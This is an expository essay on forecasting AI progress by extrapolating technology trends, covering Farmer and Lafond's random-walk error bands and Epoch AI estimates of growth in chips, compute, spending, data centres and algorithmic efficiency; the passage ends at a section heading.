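# Forecasting AI progress from several interacting technology trends

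## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

Several trends drive progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Chips perform more calculations per dollar, companies buy more of them, builders put up larger data centres, and researchers find methods that need less calculation for the same result. Forecasters often project AI's future by extrapolating each of these trends and combining them. The approach comes from the study of other technologies, such as solar panels, transistors and industrial chemicals. INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford, plans a research programme that covers both the energy transition and AI. Having many contributing trends could make a technology either harder or easier to forecast.

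### Extrapolating a trend

To extrapolate a technology trend, a forecaster calculates the average rate at which some measure of cost or performance has changed and assumes that this rate will continue. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a watt of solar module capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and only $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10% a year. Extrapolating that rate from 2013 gives a price of roughly 30 cents after ten years. Not every technology gets cheaper. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity became more expensive.

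Forecasters use a logarithmic scale for this work, on which equal ratios take up equal distances. A fall from $1,000 to $500 takes up as much room on the chart as a fall from $2 to $1. On an ordinary chart, the early solar prices are so high that everything after 1980 would look like a flat line near zero. A steady 10% yearly fall is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which makes it easy to extend. If a cost starts at p₀ and changes at a constant rate μ, then after t years it is p₀ × e^(μt), and its logarithm is log p₀ + μt. The logarithm also makes errors comparable across price levels, since a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two counts the same at $1,000 as at $1.

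A technology trend can be plotted against time or against another variable, such as cumulative production. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these and other formulas on past data and found that Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

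The 30-cent figure is a point forecast, a single number with no indication of how wrong it might be. A planner choosing between solar panels and a gas plant also needs to know how likely a price of 60 cents is. Farmer and Lafond warn that point forecasts can be dangerous when uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. They instead assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, which let them estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND, similarly advises planners to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimise around.

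### Drift, volatility and error

Two numbers describe a trend in its simplest form. *Drift* is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost or performance measure. *Volatility* is the standard deviation of those yearly changes, or roughly how much a typical year departs from the average. The table gives both for three of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, using natural logarithms. The last two columns convert them into percentages, assuming yearly changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

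| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Cost change in a middling year | Range for about two years in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 39% fall | 23% to 52% fall |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 10% fall | 5% rise to 22% fall |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 57% fall | 1% to 81% fall |

*Forecast error* is the natural logarithm of the actual value minus that of the forecast. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three, an error of about +1.1. If costs had been a third of the forecast, the error would have been −1.1.

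A *hindcast* is a forecast made as if from a past date, using only the data available then, and checked against what followed. It lets researchers test a method for forecasting twenty years ahead without waiting twenty years. Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of cost data for a technology, forecast the cost in each later year up to twenty years ahead, then moved the starting point forward one year and repeated the process. They made 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies.

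A *structural break* is a lasting change in a trend's drift or volatility. The research group Epoch AI maintains a capability index, which scores AI models on a single scale by combining many benchmarks (standard tests). Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Breaks are hard to recognise while they happen. AI chip performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most spending moved to a new generation of chips. A forecaster in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken this uneven trend for a break.

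A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same spread. A result five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 1.7 million draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 310 draws from one standard heavy-tailed alternative (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same spread). The two distributions can look alike in twenty or thirty years of data, and most technologies have no more than that.

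### Technologies made of parts

A *composite technology* is one whose performance or cost depends on several parts that improve separately. A *component curve* is the record of one such part over time. For example, chip performance per dollar is a component curve of AI, and Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 49% a year since 2023.

A technology's overall trend can hide differences between its components. In *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009) considered a hypothetical product in which 60% of the initial cost falls by about 19% with every doubling of production and the other 40% never falls. Over a thousandfold increase in production, a straight line on a logarithmic chart still fits the total cost well. By the end, however, the total has dropped to about 48% of its starting value, and the fixed part makes up five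 sixths of what remains. Extending the line would eventually predict a total cost lower than the fixed part alone, which is impossible. The fixed part has become a *bottleneck*, a component that limits the whole however much the others improve.

AI has more parts than this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, sort the drivers of progress into computation, algorithms and data, and also describe gains from computation that a model uses after training. Forecasters usually split computation further, because money, chips and buildings follow different trends. That gives six inputs:

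- Chip performance per dollar, the amount of calculation that a dollar of hardware buys.
- Spending on chips and on the training runs that use them.
- Data centres and electric power. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so money does not turn into working computation at once.
- Algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Forecasters track their *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computation is needed to reach a given level of performance.
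- Data, meaning the text, images and machine-generated examples from which a model learns. Quality matters as well as quantity.
- Computation used when a model answers. A model that works through intermediate steps before replying does better on hard problems, with no further training.

Some of these inputs multiply. If a company has ten times as much computation as before, and its new methods need only a fifth as much for the same result, it can do what would once have taken fifty times the computation. *Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an early estimate. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system of 2012,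 fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use yearly growth factors of 1.5 for chip performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. On the logarithmic scale, the drifts add up to 0.405 + 0.916 + 1.099 = 2.420.

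The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the required computation halves roughly every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, but Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence is consistent with any factor from 2 to 6. With the other two factors held at Genewein and colleagues' values, effective compute would grow between about 24,000-fold and 5.8 million-fold in five years across that range.

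The factors may also not be separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only at large scales of computation. If so, a slowdown in spending would also slow the algorithmic trend, and a forecaster who had projected the two independently would be wrong about both. Effective compute is also only an input, so forecasters must separately predict how much capability a given amount of it produces, and that prediction has its own errors.

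### Two intuitions about many parts

People tend to start from one of two intuitions about composite technologies. One is that more components mean more that can go wrong. A forecast built from three growth rates is exposed to a mistake in any of them, and Genewein and colleagues say the uncertainties in their own estimate compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. More inputs also mean more possible bottlenecks. Electricity, chip production, data or investors' patience could each hold back AI even if everything else continued on trend.

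Independent errors can partly cancel. For example, algorithms may do unusually well in a year when chips disappoint. If a total cost splits evenly among four parts and the forecast for each is typically off by 20%, independently of the rest, the forecast for the total is typically off by only 10%. When factors are multiplied, the error of the product is larger than that of any one factor, but still smaller than the sum of all their errors.

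A single mathematical model supports both intuitions. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) built it to explain why costs fall as they do. The model treats a technology as a set of components, each with a cost, and changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it. At each step, a computer picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and its dependents, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

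In the simple version of the model, where every component affects the same number of others, the number of components has no effect on the long-run rate of improvement. Whether progress is smooth depends on how the remaining cost is spread across the components. In one simulated design, four components tied for slowest, their random jumps averaged out, and the total cost fell steadily. In another, a single slow component came to dominate, and the total cost stayed flat for long stretches before dropping in large steps. The model describes trial and error in an idealised design and contains no AI data, so it cannot be used to determine which case AI resembles. It does suggest that forecasters should start by finding out whether a few components dominate and whether components tend to go wrong together, rather than by counting them.

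The assumption of independence looks doubtful for AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue fails to arrive. Such a cut would reduce chip purchases and data-centre construction at the same time, and probably research as well.

### Three meanings of "harder to forecast"

Arguments about whether AI is becoming harder to forecast often run three different claims together.

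In the simplest sense, one technology is harder to forecast than another if its absolute error is larger, meaning that at a given horizon, such as five years, the actual value is further from the forecast, measured as a ratio. By this standard, transistors, with a volatility of 0.24, were harder to forecast from one year to the next than solar modules, with a volatility of 0.15.

Relative error, which compares the miss with the progress made, reverses that ranking. Volatility was about half the drift for transistors and one and a half times the drift for solar modules, so a solar forecaster often could not be sure that the price would fall the next year. Errors can also be converted into time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold miss equals one year of progress, compared with 23 years for a tenfold miss in the price of solar modules. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility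 rises almost linearly with the rate of improvement across their 53 technologies, so large absolute errors are to be expected in any fast-moving field, however many parts it has.

The frequency of extreme errors depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its width. Suppose yearly changes follow a normal distribution with a volatility of 0.5. A tenfold surprise within one year then happens about once in 240,000 years. If the volatility doubles to 1.0, it happens about once in 47 years, even though the distribution is still normal and has no heavy tail. To show that extremes have become more common for reasons other than higher volatility, a forecaster has to measure each surprise against the volatility of its own trend. The number of trends also matters, because someone who follows 300 benchmarks will see more startling jumps than someone who follows ten, even if no single benchmark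 has become less predictable.

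## Putting an error band on a single trend

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the size of the forecast error that a trend's own volatility would normally produce, and tested it on past technologies. The formula requires only a yearly record of one cost or performance measure, so a forecaster can apply it to the trend for a single component or for a composite technology as a whole.

### A random walk with drift

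Most earlier studies fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated each year's distance from the line as a temporary disturbance. If the cost was 20% above the line one year, the forecast for the next year was back on the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift and n is a random shock, drawn each year from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. Each year starts from the previous year's actual cost, so shocks are permanent and the cost does not tend to return to the old trend line. Positive and negative shocks partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of time. It is twice as large after four years as after one.

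A fitted line and a random walk can give quite different forecasts from the same data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used a fitted line to forecast the cost of solar electricity. Expensive materials had recently pushed the actual cost above the line, so the forecast showed a sharp drop in the first year. A random walk would have started from the latest actual cost. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

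### Two sources of error

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost. This equals the last log cost minus the first, divided by m, so the years in between have no effect. The central forecast for τ years ahead extends the latest cost at that rate. This forecast is a median, so the actual cost is equally likely to land above or below it.

The forecast can go wrong because the estimated drift is wrong and because new shocks arrive. Together they give the forecast error this variance:

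K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance even if the forecaster knows the true drift exactly. The second term, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster applies the same estimate to every future year, so the resulting error grows in proportion to τ, and its variance in proportion to τ².

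With ten past changes and a volatility of 0.24, for example, the estimated drift is typically off by about 0.08 a year, which compounds to a factor of about 1.5 over five years. Drift error and future shocks add equally to the forecast's uncertainty when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, drift error adds more.

### Estimating volatility from a short record

The formula contains the true volatility, which the forecaster also has to estimate from the same m changes. With only a few years of data, that estimate can easily be too low. The error band is then too narrow, and an ordinary shock looks extreme.

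When volatility is estimated from m past changes, forecast errors measured in estimated standard deviations follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. With five past changes, a 95% band has to reach 2.78 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast, compared with 1.96 when the volatility is known. A miss of more than five estimated standard deviations happens about once in 134 forecasts, far more often than under a normal distribution. A forecaster with a short record will therefore see apparent extremes even if every underlying shock is normal. With 30 or more changes, the two distributions are close.

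### Shocks that carry over

The basic model treats each year's shock as independent of the last. In real cost records, good years tend to follow good years, a pattern called positive autocorrelation. This may be partly because many records list the average price over each year, and averaging a random walk this way makes neighbouring changes correlated.

Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock arrive again the following year. If θ is 0.63, a shock that lowers log cost by 0.10 this year lowers it by another 0.063 next year. The full variance becomes

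K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

When θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler approximation for long records and long horizons, which multiplies the original variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63 the multiplier is 1.9, so the band is about 38% wider on a logarithmic scale.

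### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has ten past changes for a technology with the same drift (0.50) and volatility (0.24) as transistors, and wants to forecast five years ahead. The central forecast is a gain of e^2.5, or about 12-fold. The table shows how the 95% band widens as the forecaster accounts for each source of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty included | Typical error (natural log) | Multiplier for a 95% band | Band for the five-year gain |
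|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 0.54 | 1.96 | 4.3-fold to 35-fold |
| Also the estimated drift | 0.66 | 1.96 | 3.4-fold to 44-fold |
| Also the estimated volatility | 0.66 | 2.26 | 2.8-fold to 54-fold |
| Also autocorrelation of 0.63 | 0.85 | 2.26 | 1.8-fold to 84-fold |

The final band is very wide, even though this is one of the steadiest trends in the history of technology. After five years, the technology could have made as little progress as the trend implies for about one year, or as much as it implies for almost nine. Counting only future shocks would give an upper limit less than half as high.

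### Testing the band on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies from a set of 66, dropping 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Each six-year window gave them five past changes (m = 5). Of the 8,212 possible hindcasts, they kept the 6,391 that reached no more than twenty years ahead. Long records supply far more hindcasts than short ones, and the 79-year record for US milk production accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391, about one in five. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

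The formula lets forecasters pool errors from very different technologies. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in error expected at that forecast horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors from a one-year forecast for milk and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors come from the same Student t distribution.

Many of the 6,391 hindcasts overlap, so they are not independent tests. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated datasets with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, made the same hindcasts on each, and checked whether the real errors resembled the simulated ones. Without autocorrelation, the model's mean squared errors were about half the real ones. With θ at 0.63, they were close to the real ones at almost every horizon from one to twenty years, and the pooled errors fitted the predicted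 distribution.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors, so some of this agreement is built in. Still, nothing guaranteed that one value would fit all twenty horizons. A more serious problem is that the individual cost records give a lower value, about 0.25 on average, which the simulations rejected. Lafond and colleagues had a similar problem in later work. Their best-fitting value changed with the length of the record and the maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the model leaves something out. The value of 0.63 may partly make up for other departures from the model, such as drifts that change over time. In the worked example, using 0.25 would narrow the band to between 2.2-fold and 69-fold.

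At long horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead, and beyond that fewer technologies have enough data to test it. The bias does not seem to be general. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies in which every method forecast slower cost reductions than occurred.

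When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes used in forecasting from four to sixteen, errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts. If drifts had often changed abruptly, the older data would have misled the forecasts and much of this improvement would have disappeared. The 53 records do contain structural breaks, and the measured errors include their effects, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make the trends useless.

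Farmer and Lafond also simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks. These shocks raised the average squared error mostly at short horizons and had little effect at long ones, because the sum of many shocks looks more normal than any single shock. Autocorrelation raised errors at medium and long horizons, as in the real data, so heavy tails could not be the main reason that the basic model fell short. This is weak evidence about rare events, because a few large jumps among thousands of hindcasts might barely change an average squared error. The real errors one and two years ahead, where heavy-tailed shocks would show up, were also somewhat larger than the model predicted, although the gap was within the range of chance.

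### Faster technologies are more volatile

For the link between volatility and the rate of improvement across the 53 technologies, the best-fitting straight line was

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

where the improvement rate is the drift with its sign reversed. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

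If volatility is roughly three quarters of the improvement rate, fast technologies are no harder to forecast than moderately fast ones when errors are measured in years of progress. A five-year forecast based on ten past changes with no autocorrelation would then typically be about two years ahead or behind, whatever the improvement rate.

The slope of the fitted line depends mostly on the only five technologies that improved faster than 0.12 a year: transistors, computer memory (DRAM), hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. These five do not lie neatly on the line. It gives a volatility of 0.40 for transistors, compared with a measured 0.24, and 0.66 for DNA sequencing, compared with a measured 0.83.

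The selection of technologies also strengthens the pattern. A technology that improves slowly and fluctuates a lot is unlikely to pass a test for statistically significant improvement. Farmer and Lafond excluded corn, for example, which had an improvement rate of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, about five times what the line gives. Including more such cases would make the link between speed and volatility look weaker.

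AI forecasters who use the line often have to extend it well beyond the data. The fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of 0.84 a year, while Genewein and colleagues' growth factors for effective compute imply a rate of 2.42. At that rate, the straight line gives a volatility of 1.86. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, K ≈ 0.51 × (improvement rate)^0.72, which describes the sample almost as well but gives only 0.96. A one-standard-deviation surprise in a single year would be a factor of 6.4 under the first fit and 2.6 under the second, and we can't tell from the historical data which is closer. Chip performance per dollar has been rising at about 0.40 a year, which is within the sample's range. For any AI trend with several years of data, measuring its volatility directly is safer than using either fit.

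### Forecasting from cumulative production

The forecasts so far have used only time as an input. Wright's law instead uses cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. In past data, this extra information hardly narrowed the error band.

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. Besides Moore's law and Wright's law, they tried annual production, a one-year lag, and two combinations of variables. They dropped the combination of time and cumulative production from the final comparison because its out-of-sample errors were large and erratic, though it fitted past data well. Accuracy differed about a tenth as much between the remaining five formulas as it did between technologies.

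Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. When cumulative production grows at a steady rate, each doubling takes the same number of years, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate that cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and that log cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two gives a drift in log cost of −0.121 a year, the same as the drift measured directly from prices.

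Lafond and colleagues worked out the error band for Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. The band reflects the same two sources of error, future shocks and uncertainty in the estimated slope, but the slope is easier to estimate if production has grown unevenly. When production grows at the same rate every year, forecasters cannot separate its effect from the effect of time. Cumulative production is especially smooth because each year's output is small compared with everything made before. If annual production grows by 10% a year with a volatility of 0.10, the volatility of cumulative production is only about 0.02 by their approximation.

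In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues used the actual future values of cumulative production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one law's forecast had a large error, the other's usually did too, in the same direction.

The choice still matters if production departs from its trend. If spending on AI chips fell by half, a forecast based on time would not change, while one based on cumulative production would show slower improvement. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases in their data to test which is right. Lafond and colleagues caution that the correlation between production and cost does not prove that production causes costs to fall. Falling costs can also increase production, because cheaper products attract more buyers.

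*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this research on time-series models and sets out an agenda for extending it. One extension is to forecast how widely people will use a technology. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for technologies whose use follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Its median forecast is that solar panels will supply 85 petawatt-hours of electricity a year in 2050, with a 90% band from 18 to 290. A forecaster who uses Wright's law for a particular date has to include this kind of uncertainty too.

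### Limits of the evidence

Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies knowing that all had improved over their full records. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear electricity, which later became more expensive. The tested band therefore describes errors for technologies that turned out to improve, and it may be too narrow for a new technology that could stall or reverse.

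The sample also contains little that resembles AI. Chemicals, plastics and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so it ends before the oil shocks of the 1970s raised the cost of many raw materials. Lafond and colleagues note that their similar dataset is probably unrepresentative because it comes from cost curves that other researchers chose to publish. Most records are so short that both teams had to pool technologies and assume the same autocorrelation for all of them.

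Almost all of the data are costs or prices per unit, and the unit can change. A television at the end of a price record may be much better than one at the beginning, so the fall in price understates the progress. This problem is worse for AI, where a new model often does things that no earlier model could do at any price. Many capability measures also have a ceiling, such as 100% on a benchmark, which a random walk in the logarithm of the score would eventually exceed. The error band is better suited to AI's inputs, such as the cost of a calculation or the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

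## Measuring AI's separate trends: chips, infrastructure and algorithms

Researchers have to estimate most of AI's input trends from incomplete evidence. They work out chip sales from company accounts, guess how much computation was used for models whose developers keep it secret, and infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models. Few of the records go back more than six years.

The ranges that researchers publish with these trends usually describe uncertainty about the past average growth rate. They leave out future shocks, so they are too narrow to serve as error bands for forecasts. For example, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth in the computation used to train frontier language models. Even if the rate stays constant, that range compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold growth over five years.

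### Chip performance per dollar

Epoch AI measures how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter, after inflation, and puts its growth at 49% a year. This average reflects the mix of chips that companies buy, so a new generation of chips raises it only as companies switch.

Epoch AI gives no range for this rate, but its other trends allow a rough check. Training computation has grown fivefold a year and training cost 3.5-fold, so computation per dollar has grown about 1.43-fold a year. In Epoch AI's earlier data on leading AI supercomputers, performance doubled every nine months and purchase cost every 13 months, which implies 1.33-fold annual growth. Genewein and colleagues use 1.5, the average for computer hardware over six decades. The small differences between these rates compound, so over ten years 1.33-fold annual growth produces a 17-fold increase and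 1.5-fold growth a 58-fold increase.

A record that starts in 2023 contains only about three yearly changes. If we estimate volatility from three changes, a 95% band has to extend 4.3 estimated standard deviations on either side of the forecast. Quarterly figures add data points, but one chip generation affects many quarters in a row, so they add less information than the same number of independent observations would.

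The measure of performance also matters. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares two measures of the same stock of chips. Its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw calculating speed grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many agents the world could run would be much too low if it used the raw figure.

### Computing capacity sold and installed

Exact chip sales are often unavailable, so Epoch AI uses financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI expresses each chip's computing power as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100. It estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026.

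Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies bought H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate from the end of that year would have overestimated quarterly sales in mid-2026 by a factor of about nine.

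Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The apparent slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started shipping its Rubin chips but, according to Epoch AI, had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. A single supplier can also affect the total. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

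Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total installed computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A summary of the data, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. This is compatible with slower growth in sales, because the total's growth rate takes time to adjust when sales growth slows. Suppose yearly sales grow sixfold for several years and then 2.5-fold. If no chips are retired, the installed total grows 3.1-fold in the first year after the slowdown, 2.7-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third. Li's 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity over the latest year fits this pattern. A forecaster who extends the 3.3-fold average is therefore partly assuming that the growth of the 2023 boom will continue.

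### Training computation and spending

The computation used to train the top five language models at each date has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 4.1-fold yearly growth for a broader set of notable models. Over five years, the two rates lead to totals that differ by a factor of 2.7, so forecasters need to specify which models they mean.

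Growth in training computation may also have slowed recently, which the long-run average would not show. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. A slowdown is hard to confirm because developers often do not disclose how much computation they use.

Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. Because training computation is growing fivefold while installed chip capacity grows 2.6-fold, the largest runs must either use a rising share of the world's chips or last longer. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time, so its share has limited room to rise. If investment continues, however, they think chip production could support training runs 100,000 times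 as large as GPT-4's by 2030, ten times what current growth would require.

Estimates of spending growth depend on whose spending they cover. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while the cost of frontier training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These two companies may have grown partly by taking business from competitors, so their rates may not apply to the industry as a whole.

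Cloud companies are less able to pay for further growth out of income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money, making further growth depend more on investors' confidence.

### Data centres and electric power

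The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This growth comes in jumps because the measure counts only the largest site at any given time. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site in November 2026, had an estimated 1.5 million.

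Construction plans give some direct evidence about the next two years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If the computing power of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2026 to about 6 million by then. Gigawatt-scale sites take about 2.1 years to build, so most possible rivals should already be under construction, and the trend will slow unless one of them is much larger than Hyperion.

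AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. Bengio and colleagues report that, on current trends, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre. They expect US power infrastructure to expand enough to support runs of around 10 gigawatts, and conclude that energy will probably not prevent continued growth before 2030. That conclusion is less certain if the largest runs need more than 10 gigawatts, as in the upper half of their range.

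Grid connections are harder to forecast from a trend. A data centre needs power at its own site, and spare generation elsewhere helps only if transmission lines can deliver it. Epoch AI's dashboard of AI trends has no growth rate for grid connections. Its closest measure is how quickly companies can build a gigawatt-scale site, which it puts at 2.1 years. A project that has to wait for a connection could take much longer.

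### How researchers infer algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from each model's release date, training computation and score on some measure of capability. They choose a level of capability and check how much computation successive models needed to reach it. If one model used 10²⁴ operations and another matched its score a year later with 2.5 × 10²³, efficiency rose fourfold.

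Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It makes few assumptions, but often only a handful of models reach the same level of performance, so one unusual model can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. This probably reflects a difference between two companies' models rather than a month of progress, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year.

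The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates computation, date and capability across many AI models. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the relationship assumed. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho co-wrote, assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any date. Ho now calls this assumption clearly false, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting it could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

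Another problem is that models soon score close to 100% on a benchmark, which then can't measure further progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Its main method gives an efficiency gain of sixfold a year, a simpler regression gives 20-fold, and direct comparisons between models give about tenfold. The choice of statistical method alone can change the estimate by a factor of three.

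### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The table shows four estimates, with the last three as listed in Epoch AI's essay.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training, including better data | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
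| Ho and colleagues | Mostly initial training | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families |
| Ho's personal estimate | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate, which excludes gains from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the measured gains. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and aim it at the tasks they care about. Millidge suspects that the older model Llama 2 still beats the newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from training that concentrates on what people measure.

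Estimates also rise when they include distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. That is a 33-fold gain if only the small model's computation is counted, but the larger model had to be trained first. Distillation lets developers catch up with the best models using less computation, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to surpass them. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives one high estimate for catching up, and favors a median because outliers affect it less.

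Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, which follows a model's initial training. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with ten times the computation, but developers publish too little data to establish a yearly trend. Ho's own tenfold figure includes a guess at the gains from post-training. The full uncertainty is therefore wider than the twofold-to-sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues give, particularly for forecasts that include post-training.

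### Algorithms whose benefit grows with scale

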